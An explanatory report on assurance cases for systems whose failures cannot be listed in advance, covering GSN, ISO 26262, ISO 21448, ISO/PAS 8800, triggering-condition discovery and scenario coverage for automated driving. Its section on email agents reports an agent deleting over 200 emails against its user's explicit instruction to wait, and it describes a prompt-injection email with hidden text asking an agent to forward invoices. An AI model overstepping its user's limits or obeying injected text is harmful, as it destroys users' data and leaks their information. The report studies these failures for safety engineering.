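# Assurance cases for systems whose failure modes cannot be listed in advance

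## What is an assurance case?

An assurance case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. When the property is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. In Britain, companies that run nuclear plants or oil platforms write safety cases for them, and independent assessors or the regulator then check them for flaws. The car industry adopted the practice later. Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to use it too. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

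A case consists of a claim, which states the property; evidence, such as test results or inspection reports; and an argument, which explains why this evidence is enough for this claim. In a report for the research institute SRI, the computer scientist John Rushby observes that older methods of assurance generally require only the evidence. DO-178C, the guidelines for software in civil aircraft, contains 71 objectives for developers to meet but doesn't explain why meeting them should make the software safe. An assurance case writes that reasoning down so that reviewers can challenge it. The argument is rarely a proof. Nobody can test every path through a program of even moderate size, so even strong evidence can leave the claim uncertain.

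### A small example

Many engineers draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. It has six main types of node. A goal states a claim, a strategy explains how a goal follows from the goals beneath it, and a solution points to an item of evidence. Context nodes pin down what the words refer to. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and a justification gives the author's reason for thinking an approach acceptable. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) contains a worked example about a fictional factory press. In slightly simplified words, part of its tree runs like this:

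- Goal: the press is acceptably safe to operate in this plant. (Context: the press design, the way people operate it, the plant.)
  - Strategy: address every identified operating hazard. (Context: the list of identified operating hazards.)
    - Goal: the risk of the plunger trapping an operator's hands is low enough.
    - Goal: the risk of the drive machinery trapping an operator's hands is low enough.
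      - Goal: a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts.
        - Goal: the design provides adequate protection.
          - Solution: inspection report.
      - Goal: the press halts safely if anyone tampers with the cage.
    - Goal: the risk of the drive machinery trapping an operator's upper body is low enough.
  - Strategy: show compliance with every applicable safety standard and regulation.

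The notation makes it easy to see that the branch about tampering has no evidence under it yet. The Working Group points out that the notation does not make the argument true. According to the summary in iTeh's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international standard on assurance cases specifies their terms and top-level structure but sets no requirement on the quality of their contents.

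This tree arguably needs an assumption node, but it has none. The first strategy covers only the identified hazards, while the top goal is that the press is safe, so the reader must assume that no serious hazard was missed. For a similar strategy elsewhere in the standard, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group explicitly states the assumption that the analysts have found all credible hazards.

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose makers claim that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is unexpected wind shear higher up. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, from an undercutting one, which is a reason to doubt it. A photograph of the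 press running without its cage would rebut the claim about the cage. Learning that the inspector had examined an earlier model would undercut the claim, because the cage might well be there but the report would no longer be a reason to think so. Rushby's report for SRI compares defeaters to hazards, in that reviewers can search for them systematically, and recommends the search to counter confirmation bias.

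### Where the practice came from

Britain's nuclear industry began writing safety cases after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. According to guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), site licences under that year's Nuclear Installations Act still require operators to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Other industries followed, mostly after disasters. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin in 1976. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167, the official inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. The early cases were long prose narratives.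 The demand for an explicit argument dates from the late 1970s, when British engineers assessing an American reactor design found no good way to fit its computer-based shutdown system into the narrative. It is harder to establish whether safety cases prevent accidents. By SRI's account, reportable offshore accidents in Britain fell by more than 75% within a decade of the new regime, but much else changed offshore in those years. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed six British industries and listed the lack of empirical evidence as an open problem, along with the complaint that some companies treat the document as a formality.

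### Starting from a list of failures

A case like the one for the press depends on a list of hazards. In conventional functional safety, which deals with harm from malfunctioning equipment, analysts have well-established methods for producing that list.

Failure mode and effects analysis starts with individual components. The analyst asks how each one can fail and traces the consequences. For example, the switch on the press's safety cage might stick in the closed position. The controller would then register an open cage as closed, the press would run, and an operator could reach the drive belts.

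Fault tree analysis works backward from an accident. The analyst identifies what could cause it, then what could cause each of those events, until the causes are failures of individual parts. An "or" gate joins causes that are each sufficient alone, and an "and" gate joins causes that must occur together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that once in 1,000 hours a control fault sends the plunger down while an operator is loading the press, and that the light curtain meant to stop it fails one time in 100. An injury requires both failures, so the rate is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 100,000 hours. The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, which they would not be if a power surge could cause both at once.

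Carmakers do this work under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018. They combine each hazard with a driving situation and rate the result on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal). Exposure, meaning how often the vehicle is in a situation where the error could cause harm, runs from E0 to E4. Controllability runs from C0, where drivers in general could avoid the harm, to C3, where few or none could. Together, the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D. If none of the ratings is zero, the level depends on the sum of the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. Steering that locks at motorway speed would probably be rated S3, E4 and C3, which gives D. An equally deadly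 and uncontrollable failure that could hurt someone only in very rare conditions (E1) would be rated A. The level then applies to the safety requirements for that hazard and to the components that implement them, and it determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test each one.

### A detector with no part broken

All of this presupposes that engineers can say what each part should do. A switch that reads "closed" when the cage is open has clearly failed. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) ask what the corresponding statement would be for a component that recognises pedestrians. ISO 26262 rests on the assumption that developers specify a component's behaviour completely and can check each step of the design against the specification. But rules seem to capture human categories such as "pedestrian" only in part, and people also need examples. The paper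 gives one partial rule, that pedestrians must be under nine feet tall, which lets software discard any taller detection as false. This rule removes one kind of error but does not help the software decide which of the shorter shapes at the roadside are people.

Machine learning avoids the difficulty by training the detector on labelled images. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives a clear reason not to treat those images as the specification. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, including those nobody has seen, whereas a training set covers only the cases in it. A detector that fits the training set is correct about those images, within the limits of the learning method, but this doesn't establish how it will behave on a new image.

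Salay and colleagues also conclude that the existing failure analysis applies unchanged to a learned component, because it fails only by giving a wrong output for some input, as most software does. This seems right for failure modes, since any analyst can write "detector misses pedestrian" in the table, but listing the causes is harder. The switch might fail because of a worn spring, and a laboratory can measure how often springs wear out. The detector might miss a man in a dark coat bending over a pram at dusk in front of a wet hedge, even though the camera, computer and code all work as designed. Nobody can list all such combinations, let alone estimate how often each occurs.

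ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) therefore includes a component's inability to comprehend its surroundings among the things the standard cannot account for. Such a gap in specification or performance is usually called a functional insufficiency, and a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers it. Testing alone cannot close the gap because engineers cannot fully verify what they cannot fully specify, a point that *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) makes about perception. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), safety requirements for learning systems still rarely come as complete formal specifications and are instead scattered across regulations, incident reports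 and the unspoken expectations of experts.

A manufacturer can make the problem smaller by restricting where and when the car drives itself. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which a system is meant to operate. One ODD might be motorways, in daylight and without snow, at up to 100 km/h. In a GSN tree, the ODD would appear beside the top goal as context. A motorway has far fewer pedestrians than a high street, but there can still be some, because drivers get out of broken-down cars.

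Residual risk is the risk that remains after all such measures. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a nuclear plant, where some chance of a radiological spill always remains, however small, and someone with authority must decide whether to accept it. Engineers have at least thought of a spill, but part of the detector's residual risk comes from scenes that nobody has identified, so the person who accepts that risk has no description of those scenes.

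### "Handle my email"

An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or running code. Suppose its owner connects it to her inbox and types "handle my email". It can presumably delete old newsletters, except the one she reads. It must also decide whether to trust an email saying that a supplier's bank details have changed, and whether to send a former colleague a file that she would have sent without hesitation when they worked together. A good human assistant would get most of these decisions right but would struggle to write down the rules. As with the detector, the failure mode is easy to state (the agent does something its owner would not have wanted), but the circumstances that produce it cannot all be listed. *The Missing Layer* (2026) makes the general point that turning what people intend into something a machine can check has not yet matured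 into a recognisable engineering discipline.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had a related problem in February 2026 with an agent called OpenClaw. It had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox before she pointed it at her larger, real one. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which the agent runs commands to delete mail in bulk while Yue asks what it is doing. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, says her instruction was lost during compaction, a process that shortens the text a model is working from when it grows too long.

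Yue had written down the rule that mattered, so this is not purely a case of a missing specification. But compaction is meant to drop text, so it is not obvious which part an analyst would mark as broken. The weeks of good behaviour are troubling for a different reason, because someone might have put that sort of evidence in a solution node.

Nobody was trying to make that agent misbehave, but an attacker can do so through prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. For example, a stranger might send an email that ends with a request, in white letters on a white background, to forward the month's invoices to an outside address. Forbidding the agent to act on any request in an email would stop this attack, but it would also prevent most of the work the owner wanted the agent to do. *ARGUS* (2026) concerns attacks on tasks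 of this kind, where the right action depends on what the agent finds while doing the task.

Carmakers cannot list every scene their detectors will get wrong, but they still have to persuade a regulator that the car is safe enough to sell. What can they offer instead of a list, and could the same kind of argument justify certifying an agent that reads whatever strangers send it?

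## How does the automotive standard deal with failures nobody has listed?

ISO 21448 is the car industry's standard for harm that occurs when nothing has broken. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which it defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies (ISO, 2022). It applies to systems that rely on complex sensors and software to understand their surroundings, from automatic emergency braking to driverless cars. A separate standard covers deliberate attacks.

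### How low sun becomes a collision

The standard rests on a model of cause and effect. Suppose a car with a camera-based pedestrian detector is heading into a low winter sun when a man steps off the kerb. In ISO's terms, the accident might develop like this:

- Triggering condition: the sun shines into the lens from just behind the man.
- Functional insufficiency: the detector cannot reliably pick out a dark figure against glare.
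- Output insufficiency: the detector reports an empty road.
- Hazardous behaviour: the car does not brake.
- Hazardous event: the car does not brake while the man is in its path.
- Harm: the car hits him, because neither he nor the driver reacts in time.

The accident happens only if all of these links are present. Glare does no harm if the detector can cope with it, and even a detector that can't may work perfectly well at noon. Engineers can therefore prevent the accident at several points, such as by adding a radar or slowing the car whenever the sun dazzles the camera.

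ISO gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the car cannot process because the specification omits it, and lists a sensor's limited range as a limit of performance. In its main example of a triggering condition, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a car on that occasion, and ISO does not say what that was. In a real investigation, engineers would spend most of their effort finding it. ISO calls a condition a potential triggering condition until engineers establish that it can lead to hazardous behaviour.

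Misuse by the driver can also be a triggering condition. For example, a driver who switches on a motorway function in a town may cause the car to miss a stop sign. Falling asleep while supervising the car is not a triggering condition, because it prevents the driver from correcting the car's mistake but does not cause it.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, argue that this model needs a better account of time. A detector processes a stream of images, and missing an obstacle in one of them rarely matters because the car can brake harder a moment later. Missing it in many images during the same approach can cause a crash. They propose that engineers specify the dangerous pattern of misses, such as the total time for which the detector fails to detect an obstacle. They also classify the conditions of a scene by whether they affect what the sensors receive and whether they affect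 the harm that follows if the car misbehaves. For a camera, an obstacle's colour affects only what the sensor receives, the road's slipperiness affects only the harm, and the obstacle's presence affects both. Analysts can ignore conditions that affect neither.

### Four areas and a loop

ISO 21448 divides all the scenarios a car could meet into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. A draft of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), labels the two hazardous areas 2 and 3.

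| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses in clear daylight and the car stops | Area 4: a scene nobody has considered, which the car handles well |
| Hazardous | Area 2: a pedestrian crosses in front of a low sun and the car may not stop | Area 3: a scene nobody has considered, which the car handles badly |

The work aims to shrink Areas 2 and 3. Discovering a hazardous scenario moves it from Area 3 to Area 2, and changing the car so that it handles the scenario safely moves it to Area 1. The table gives no specific example for Area 3 because any hazardous scenario that could be listed there would already be known, and so would belong in Area 2.

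Czarnecki and Kuwajima summarise the process in the standard, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers specify the function, its ODD and the rules for how the car should drive.
2. They identify hazards, rate their severity, exposure and controllability, and set acceptance criteria for the risk.
3. For each hazard that could injure someone and that people could not easily control, they look for the functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could cause it, and estimate how likely it is.
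4. They test the car in the known hazardous scenarios, then explore in search of unknown ones.
5. They evaluate the residual risk and decide whether to recommend release.
6. After release, they monitor the cars and feed any new problem back into the process.

If the risk does not meet the criteria at any stage, the engineers modify the system and repeat the process. They might fit a better sensor, hand control to the driver in some conditions, or restrict the function so it no longer operates in fog.

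Step 5 includes the claim that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. ISO 21448 requires engineers to evaluate this risk and argue that such scenarios together cause harm rarely enough, which they can do without claiming to have found every one. In the safety case for the factory press, engineers made no such claim and assumed that their list was complete.

Two definitions connect this claim to evidence. An acceptance criterion sets the level of risk that counts as reasonable. ISO's example is one accident per X kilometres, with X derived from traffic statistics. A validation target is a test result that would be evidence that the car meets the criterion, such as no hazardous behaviour in Y hours of driving. This allows an argument to cover failures that nobody has described. If test drivers use the same sorts of roads as customers, in the same sorts of weather, they will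 meet unknown conditions about as often as customers do, and they can count the car's mistakes without having predicted them. ISO's definitions give no values for X and Y, so a manufacturer has to choose the numbers and defend them. The choice is partly ethical, because ISO defines unreasonable risk by what society finds morally acceptable.

### Guidance for components that learn

ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies in AI, but most of its guidance is not specific to AI. In December 2024, ISO published a companion, ISO/PAS 8800, as a Publicly Available Specification, which it can issue faster than a full standard. The document, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. It adds a model of how errors arise in these components, a method for deriving their safety requirements, and guidance on managing training and test data.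 It also covers AI that does not need to understand the car's surroundings, such as software that tunes an engine. Developers still identify the vehicle's hazards under the older standards.

ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk, because uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly. Unlike developers working through the objectives in DO-178C, those following ISO/PAS 8800 have to explain why their evidence is enough, and a reviewer has to decide whether to believe them.

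Both documents remain current, and ISO is revising both. On 3 July 2026, ISO circulated a new working draft of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* for study. On 7 October 2026, it registered the first two parts of a planned series of full standards to follow ISO/PAS 8800. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* covers definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* covers general requirements. The German standards body, DIN, also lists an international report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, on which work began in June 2026.

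### Guide words and control loops

To shrink Area 3, engineers need a way to find conditions they have not thought of. One technique, hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), came from the chemical industry. Analysts combine each thing a system should do with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". Czarnecki and Kuwajima apply these to braking for a stationary vehicle. "No" means the car stops braking when it should continue, "less" means it brakes too weakly, and "more" means it brakes so hard that the car behind may run into it. This produces a list of dangerous behaviours but not their possible causes.

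Zendel and colleagues applied the technique to causes in *CV-HAZOP* (2015), where CV stands for computer vision. They divided the path from the world to the software's output into light sources, the medium the light travels through, objects, the camera and the algorithm. They listed the parameters of each and combined every parameter with guide words. For example, applying "more" to the brightness of a light source suggests overexposure, which the low sun can cause. This produced a public checklist of more than 900 hazards. They then marked where these hazards appeared in two popular test sets for stereo vision, which estimates distance from a pair of images, and ran six algorithms on the test sets. The algorithms did worse at the marked hazards than on average.

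That is reasonable evidence that the checklist identifies real difficulties, at least for stereo vision. It is weaker evidence about the difficulties missing from the checklist. The guide words force analysts to consider every box in a table, but the analysts still have to think of something to put in each one. Someone who reads "other than" beside "object" might think of a shop-window dummy but not of a life-sized photograph of a cyclist on the back of a van.

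The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in how a system is controlled. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls what. For emergency braking, the software controls the brakes and receives information from the sensors. The analysts then ask how each command could be unsafe. The software might fail to brake when it should, brake when it shouldn't, brake too late, or release the brakes too soon. Finally, they ask why it might do so. Perhaps the sun dazzled the camera and the software misread the road, or the driver overrode the software even though it had read the road correctly.

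STPA suits accidents that no single component explains. ISO describes a motorway assistant that steers while the driver supervises, with a second camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. An accident happens only if one condition leads the car onto a wrong path, another prevents the second camera from noticing an inattentive driver, and the driver is inattentive at that moment. An engineer who studied the steering alone might reasonably assume that the driver would step in. But STPA depends on the quality of the diagram, and the analyst must know something about cameras to trace a "false picture of the road" to "low sun". *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) adds that STPA cannot quantify the interactions it finds.

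### Starting from the scenery

Analysts can also start with the car's surroundings and look for anything that might disrupt its driving. They can use an ontology of scene factors, which is a structured list of what a scene can contain and how those things relate. A widely used scheme has six layers: the road and its signs, roadside structures, temporary changes such as roadworks, vehicles and other movable objects, weather and light, and digital information such as the state of a traffic light.

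Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, tried this on the robot vehicle SPIDER. It has four lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses, and it brakes if an object comes too close. The researchers started with a simple ODD: a one-way road in clear weather, with dry asphalt and a stationary object at the end. They built a database of potential triggering conditions from published classifications and added the conditions to this scene one at a time. With help from developers and other experts, they discussed how each condition might affect the robot's sensing, processing, decisions or brakes.

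Heavy snow could shorten the lidars' range so that the robot detected an object too late. In heavy fog, the lidars might register the fog itself as an object and make the robot brake unnecessarily. The proposed remedies included adding radar to cope with snow and improving the detection software to cope with fog.

Heavy rain creates a problem even if the lidars see perfectly. The robot calculates how far from an object it must start to react:

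d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b

Here v is its speed, ρ its response time, a its maximum acceleration during that time, and b its assumed deceleration when braking. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with the researchers' values of 1 second, 2 m/s² and 5 m/s², the distance is 13.9 + 1 + 25.2, or about 40 metres. If wet asphalt reduced the real deceleration to 3 m/s² (an invented figure), the formula would give 57 metres with that value, but the robot would still not respond until it was 40 metres away. The researchers suggest making the software recognise rain and assume weaker brakes.

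The study is qualitative, and its severity and exposure ratings rest on judgement. Adding one condition at a time makes causes easier to identify, but it can miss dangerous combinations. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, takes a step towards combinations by connecting triggering conditions to commercial software for generating driving tests. The software translates each condition into physical limits. Heavy snow means visibility of at most 500 metres, light between 1 and 2,000 lux, and 0.8 times the normal friction. Night means light below 1 lux. If a tester selects both, the software applies the stricter limit wherever they conflict, so heavy snow at night has the visibility limit for snow and the light limit for night. A potential triggering condition is confirmed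 when the car performs worse with it than without it.

Treating a combination as a set of stricter limits is practical, but it can miss effects that only the combination produces. At night, for example, headlights reflect off falling snow and can fill a camera's image with bright specks, which neither darkness nor reduced visibility describes. An ontology also contains only what somebody put in it, so it helps analysts remember ordinary things they forgot, such as wet roads, but does little to help them find things its creators never thought of.

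### Letting the data object

Adee and colleagues, most of whom work at the car parts supplier Bosch, reverse the order by first writing down what the experts believe and then searching recorded drives for scenes that don't fit those beliefs.

Adee and colleagues used a test car with four lidars on its roof and a neural network that detected other vehicles. They recorded mostly on European motorways and compared the network's detections with labels showing where the vehicles really were. They counted a vehicle with no matching detection as a miss. They report around 20,000 instances of data, but their counts by road type add up to about 200,500.

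The experts' beliefs are written as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. The first version had three direct causes of misses: occlusion (something blocks the view of a vehicle), truncation (part of the vehicle lies outside the sensor's view) and reflection. Weather affected road conditions and light, which affected reflection. The researchers filled in the probabilities by counting cases in 80% of the data. If that data included 1,000 fully visible vehicles without reflections, and the detector missed 10 of them, the probability of a miss in those circumstances would be 1%.

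They then looked for surprises in the remaining 20%. An observation's p-value here is the share of the first part of the data that was at least as improbable. A p-value below 0.05 means the observation is among the most surprising 5%. A scene usually contains many vehicles, and the method flags it if more than 5% of its observations are that surprising. In a scene with 40 vehicles, about two surprises would be expected, and three would be enough to flag it.

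The method flagged about 3.7% of the test scenes on average, few enough for people to examine. For misses, the experts looked at the run with the most flagged scenes. They suggested a new triggering condition for 33 of these scenes and none for 29. They most often suggested heavy traffic and vehicle dimensions, in 20 scenes each. They also noticed cars on trailers in five scenes and label errors, which are not road conditions, in eight.

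The researchers put three of the suggestions through a second test. They added each to the network, recalculated the probabilities and checked whether fewer scenes were flagged. They also tried removing truncation. The experts made the final decision.

| Change to the network | Variable tested | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add traffic density | Misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
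| Add traffic density | Occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | Reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Add type of road | Misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Add vehicle activity (parked, moving and so on) | Misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Remove truncation | Misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The verdict on type of road was inconclusive because only 863 data points came from urban roads, against 199,645 from motorways.

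The method improves on a checklist because it can reject the experts' guesses. However, the only condition the study confirmed was traffic density, which the paper's introduction already mentions as a possible influence on lidar. The study therefore shows that the method can find a condition missing from a particular diagram, which is easier than finding one that nobody has thought of. The cars on trailers were perhaps a better example of a condition nobody had thought of, but the data had no label for them, so the researchers could not test the idea.

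The method also cannot flag a condition that is absent from the recordings. It may fail to flag a condition that often causes misses, because frequent misses are not surprising. If some unknown factor makes the detector miss 40% of partly hidden vehicles, the network learns a high miss rate for such vehicles and may not flag the misses. A fall in flagged scenes doesn't prove that traffic causes the misses, and Adee and colleagues accept that an unidentified third variable might account for the effect.

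### Following fog to a new test

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example written for the British Standards Institution, traces what happens after engineers have found a condition. It concerns a camera-based stop-sign detector.

The first requirement, which does not mention fog, is that the detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of the sign. Engineers convert this and two related requirements into a target they can use in training, which is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real, and how accurately it places them.

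They then study the operating environment and the known weaknesses of such detectors, and list six features that could cause trouble: fog (at four levels from none to high), glare from the low sun (at angles of 0, 30 and 60 degrees), rain, the general level of light, damage to the sign, and anything that partly hides it. They use this list to set a second requirement, that the detector must reach 0.90 across the whole stated range of all six features. A detector that passed only on clear days would have met the original target but would fail this one.

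The new requirement also means that the developers need images for every workable combination of the six features. Multiplying the levels gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, although some of them could hardly occur. The example starts from about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign on German roads, which would be too few if each type needed one image for each combination. Hawkins fills gaps with artificial images, using mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add glare and rain.

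Finally, people who did not develop the detector assemble a separate set of test images, including difficult combinations, such as fog, poor light and a partly hidden sign together. They also add increasing amounts of artificial haze to find the level at which the score drops below 0.90. The chosen detector meets the target up to a haze level of 0.5.

That number is a setting in image-processing software. To use it as a safety limit, someone must work out what density of real fog it corresponds to. Hawkins also wants evidence that the detector does at least as well in fog as a competent human driver. Beyond the limit, other parts of the car have to keep it safe. Hawkins suggests, for example, that software could check images before they reach the detector, reject those that are too dark or too noisy, and put the car into a safe state. Engineers could make this software reject foggy images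 too, or exclude dense fog from the ODD.

### Why the list stays incomplete

Researchers acknowledge that no mature method finds every triggering condition. Adee and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 provides a non-exhaustive list of factors but no concrete method for discovering new conditions. They say their own network might still be incomplete after many rounds of correction. Czarnecki and Kuwajima make a similar complaint about finding functional insufficiencies in a system's design. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues write that the real world contains infinitely many triggering conditions, which people cannot cover manually.

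More effort would help, but there are reasons to doubt that any amount would produce a complete list. One is that engineers don't fully agree on what belongs on it. The SPIDER analysis counts wet asphalt as a triggering condition because it lengthens the stopping distance. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's scheme, a triggering condition must affect the system's input, so asphalt that only makes the wheels slip would not qualify. Both teams would presumably want the robot to stop in time, but because their definitions differ, neither could check its list against the other's by counting entries.

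The entries are also broad. "Heavy snow" covers an enormous number of scenes, which differ in the size of the flakes, where snow sits on the sensor and what coats pedestrians are wearing. A car may handle all ten snowy scenes in a test and fail in another. Engineers could then record a new triggering condition or a more precise version of the old one, and the choice is partly a matter of taste.

Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that the conditions depend on the system. Fog can hide a sign from a camera, and it can make a lidar report an object that isn't there. Replacing a sensor therefore changes the list, and retraining a detector can change it too, even if the camera and code stay the same. Developers who add thousands of foggy images to the training data may improve the detector in fog but, without noticing, make it worse at recognising people in bright sun. Some scenarios would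 then move from Area 1 back to Area 3, because the car would no longer handle them and the engineers would still believe that it did. So ISO/PAS 8800 includes guidance on revalidating and reapproving a component after retraining, and on periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument while the cars are in use.

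## When have enough driving scenarios been tested?

No method finds every triggering condition, so a carmaker needs another basis for deciding when to stop looking and release the car. Engineers often use scenario coverage, the share of a defined set of situations, or combinations of factors, that they have tested. The meaning of a 100% score depends on who defined the set and how.

### From a sentence to a test

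Engineers describe scenarios at different levels of detail, which Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, call functional, logical and concrete. A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario turns the words into parameters and gives each one a range. A concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value, which makes it specific enough to run. Schütt, Braun and colleagues (2021), in *SCEML*, use the example of a car turning right across the path of a bicycle:

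| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional | At an intersection, the car turns right and a bicycle crosses the street |
| Logical | Lane width 2.5–3.5 m, car's speed 1.0–2.0 m/s, bicycle's speed 0.8–1.2 m/s |
| Concrete | Lane width 3.0 m, car's speed 1.3 m/s, bicycle's speed 1.0 m/s |

In steps of 0.1, these ranges contain 11 × 11 × 5 = 605 concrete scenarios. In steps of 0.01, they contain 418,241. The example also leaves out the weather, the light and the cyclist's clothes. Nobody can test every concrete scenario, and the share tested depends on the step size. Menzel and colleagues mention systematic ways to pick representative values, such as those at the edges of a range, but note that these do not show how much coverage would be meaningful.

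### Coverage of factors and ranges

The simplest measure is whether every factor in the ODD appears in the scenarios. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp calculated this in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) for recorded traffic, which developers use to create tests. They used drone videos of German motorways covering more than 40,000 km of driving. They sorted the data into ten categories, such as another vehicle cutting in, and 18 tags, such as the presence of a truck, which gives 180 combinations of category and tag. If N is the number of recorded scenarios for a combination, and developers want at least n of each, coverage is the average of min(n, N)/n over all 180.

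Coverage was 100% for n = 10 but lower for n = 100, because the rarest combination had only 12 examples. All the tags describe vehicles and their movements, so even 100% coverage is no evidence that fog has been tested enough.

The researchers also checked whether their ten categories covered everything in the recordings. About 75% of moments fell into at least one category. Adding a category for a car with no vehicle ahead of it would raise this to 100% without any new recordings. De Gelder and colleagues point out that replacing all ten categories with "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would do the same. The 75% result was arguably more useful than 100% would have been in either case, because it led the researchers to examine the moments that fit no category.

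To measure coverage of a parameter's range, engineers divide the range into intervals and count how many contain a test. Suppose they test the crossing bicycle at 0.85, 0.95 and 1.05 m/s. They have covered 75% of its speed range if they divide it into four equal intervals, but 100% if they divide it into two. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) lists this arbitrary choice of intervals among the reasons not to rely on coverage when deciding when to stop testing.

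A score that combines several measures also depends on how they are weighted. *WM-Cov* (2026) uses a weighted average of the coverage of single factors and of pairs. A set of tests that covers every value of each factor but only 60% of pairs scores 80% when the two measures count equally and 96% when single factors have nine-tenths of the weight. There is no agreed passing score, and practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) still found it difficult to set coverage targets, or even to judge what coverage they could achieve.

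### Ten factors, 24 tests

Many failures happen only when several conditions occur together. Ten factors with four values each, such as four kinds of weather and four kinds of road, have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At ten minutes each on a test track, running them all would take about 20 years.

Covering every pair of values takes far fewer tests. There are 45 ways to choose two factors out of ten, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 720 pairs in all. A single test covers 45 of them, so at least 16 tests are needed. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) gives a set of 24 tests that covers all pairs for twelve such factors. If two of the factors are ignored, the same 24 tests cover all 720 pairs for the remaining ten.

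A smaller case makes it easier to see what such a set omits. Three factors with two values each have eight combinations, and these four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Light | Road | Object ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Car |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Pedestrian |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Pedestrian |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Car |

The car has been tested with a pedestrian at night, a pedestrian on a wet road, and a wet road at night, but never with a pedestrian on a wet road at night, probably the combination an engineer would worry about most.

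With ten factors, the gap is larger. There are 7,680 combinations of three values, and 24 tests can cover at most 24 × 120 = 2,880 of them, or 37.5%. For combinations of four values, the limit is 9.4%.

Studies by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) between 1999 and 2004 support accepting such gaps. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most of the software failures studied, and all or nearly all involved at most six. NIST therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six values. Covering all combinations of six would take at least 4⁶ = 4,096 tests here, which is practical in simulation.

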